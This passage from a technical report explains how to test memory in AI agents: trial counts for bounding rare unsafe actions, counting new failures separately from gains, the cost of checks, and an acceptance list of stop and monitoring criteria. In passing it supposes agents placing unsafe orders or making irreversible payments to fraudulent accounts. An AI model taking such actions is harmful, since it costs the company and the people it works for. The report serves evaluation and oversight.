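Suppose reading the receipt costs 1/4 and keeping it available costs 1/32. Reading it saves 3/8 if the first project is finished and 1/8 if it isn't. The agent should therefore read it only when the first project is finished, which gives

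½ × (3/8 − 1/4) − 1/32 = 1/32

If the agent read the receipt every time, the average saving would only equal the cost of reading it, so the company would lose the 1/32 it spent on keeping the receipt. This supports storing a summary with a link and a condition for opening the link.

Another result concerns elaborate methods for choosing what to keep. Let Δ be the most that any available choice could save compared with keeping whatever the agent uses most often. A method that estimates the value of each choice is sure to beat that simple rule if

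Δ > 2ε + ζ + k

where ε is the largest error in the estimates, ζ is how far the method falls short of the best choice by its own estimates, and k is the extra cost of choosing. A company would have to estimate all of these quantities, so the results are more useful for deciding what to measure than for calculating an answer.

In these experiments, the tokens saved by using memory depended on how many questions reused it. LoCoMo, another set of questions about long conversations, has about 200 per history. Writing a short memory and searching the archive used 2,326 input tokens per question, compared with 32,040 for rereading the full history. LongMemEval has only one question per history, and there the memory approach used slightly more input tokens than rereading everything.

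### How many trials are enough

Unsafe actions may be rare, so a small test can easily miss them. Suppose the agent takes no unsafe action in 300 independent trials. The 95% upper bound on the true rate p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A rate of about 1% is therefore still possible, which would mean about 100 unsafe orders a year for an agent that places 10,000. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no unsafe orders.

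Comparing two groups requires more trials. Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe actions from 1% to 3%, using a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The usual approximation for the number of trials in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 765

Four groups and three kinds of task bring the total to 9,180 trials. A company with a smaller budget should concentrate on groups 2 and 3. Giving both groups the same tasks and comparing the results task by task usually reduces the number of trials needed.

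The trials also have to be independent. If 300 trials come from 30 notes with ten tasks each, one badly worded note can cause ten failures. With a correlation of 0.5 between trials that share a note, the 300 trials are worth only

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 1% to about 5%.

Published studies have the same limits. Yang and colleagues had only 16 cases in which a memory containing the answer could have spoiled a correct response. They calculate that they could have detected only a harm rate of 44% or higher. Results can also vary between runs. In one of Mishra and Mishra's settings, the same memory system with the same model scored 45%, 90% and 75% on three randomly generated sets of tasks.

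### New failures and the cost of checking

Suppose the agent gets 80 of 100 orders right without memory and 85 with it. Memory may have corrected five orders and caused no new errors, or corrected 15 and caused ten new errors. The second result is more worrying because people may have stopped checking the orders that the agent used to get right. The tester should therefore count gains and new failures separately, as MemDev-Bench does with Rescue and Harm. Memory can cause new failures only among the 80 orders that the agent gets right without it, so the harm rate in the second case is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%.

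Extra checks belong in the same account, because an agent can look safe simply by rechecking everything. For example, suppose that over 1,000 orders, memory corrects 150 mistakes that would each have taken 30 minutes to fix and causes 20 new ones that each take 120 minutes. It also adds a one-minute check to every order. The time saved is

150 × 30 − 20 × 120 − 1,000 × 1 = 1,100 minutes

If each check takes three minutes, the company loses 900 minutes instead. Actions that nobody can undo, such as a payment to a fraudulent account, shouldn't go into this average and need a separate limit.

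A check can also block good changes. Lin and colleagues replayed 130 memory updates proposed by DeepSeek Flash. Accepting all of them introduced new errors in 13 cases. There were no new errors when an entry was accepted only if it and everything it relied on passed a check. But for 114 updates from GLM-5.3-Flash, accepting everything did no new damage. The same check slightly increased the average loss there because it blocked some correct changes.

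Tests should measure resource use over the whole task, since a small change in memory can alter how many steps an agent takes. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting a random 10% of an agent's earlier reasoning cut its total input by 60.5%, while deleting 20% cut it by only 44%. Tests should also measure the time spent building and searching memory. Zhou and colleagues compared 12 memory systems and found that highly structured ones took far longer to build and search, but their gains in accuracy did not consistently match the extra time.

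### An acceptance list

**Ask for:**

- Results for all four groups on all three kinds of task, using the model and reasoning settings that the company will use. Include a short trial without memory for each model, because *REM* (2026) found that memory helped some coding agents and made the strongest ones worse.
- Separate counts of gains, new failures, unsafe actions, checks and questions to people.
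- The number of independent notes and scenarios behind each figure, and who ran the test.
- A sample of failures sorted by the step that went wrong.

**Stop deployment if:**

- The agent takes a serious, irreversible action with memory that it doesn't take without it. Resume only when software outside the model blocks that action.
- The upper bound on unsafe actions exceeds a limit that the company set before the test.
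- The agent often keeps following rules after their premises have failed, even with the correct record in its context window.

If the reasons cause new failures, the company can keep them in storage and leave them out of the context window until a premise changes.

**Monitor afterwards:**

- New failures, checks and overridden rules. Repeat the test whenever the model or the memory software changes.
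- A small random share of low-risk tasks done without memory, so that there is still something to compare with.
- The entries behind repeated mistakes. *Magnolia* (2026), a chemistry agent, kept reproducing an outdated setting until someone corrected the stored entry.
- Whether finished tasks leave usable records. *MemAudit* (2026) found that agents can complete a task and still fail to store what a later session would need.
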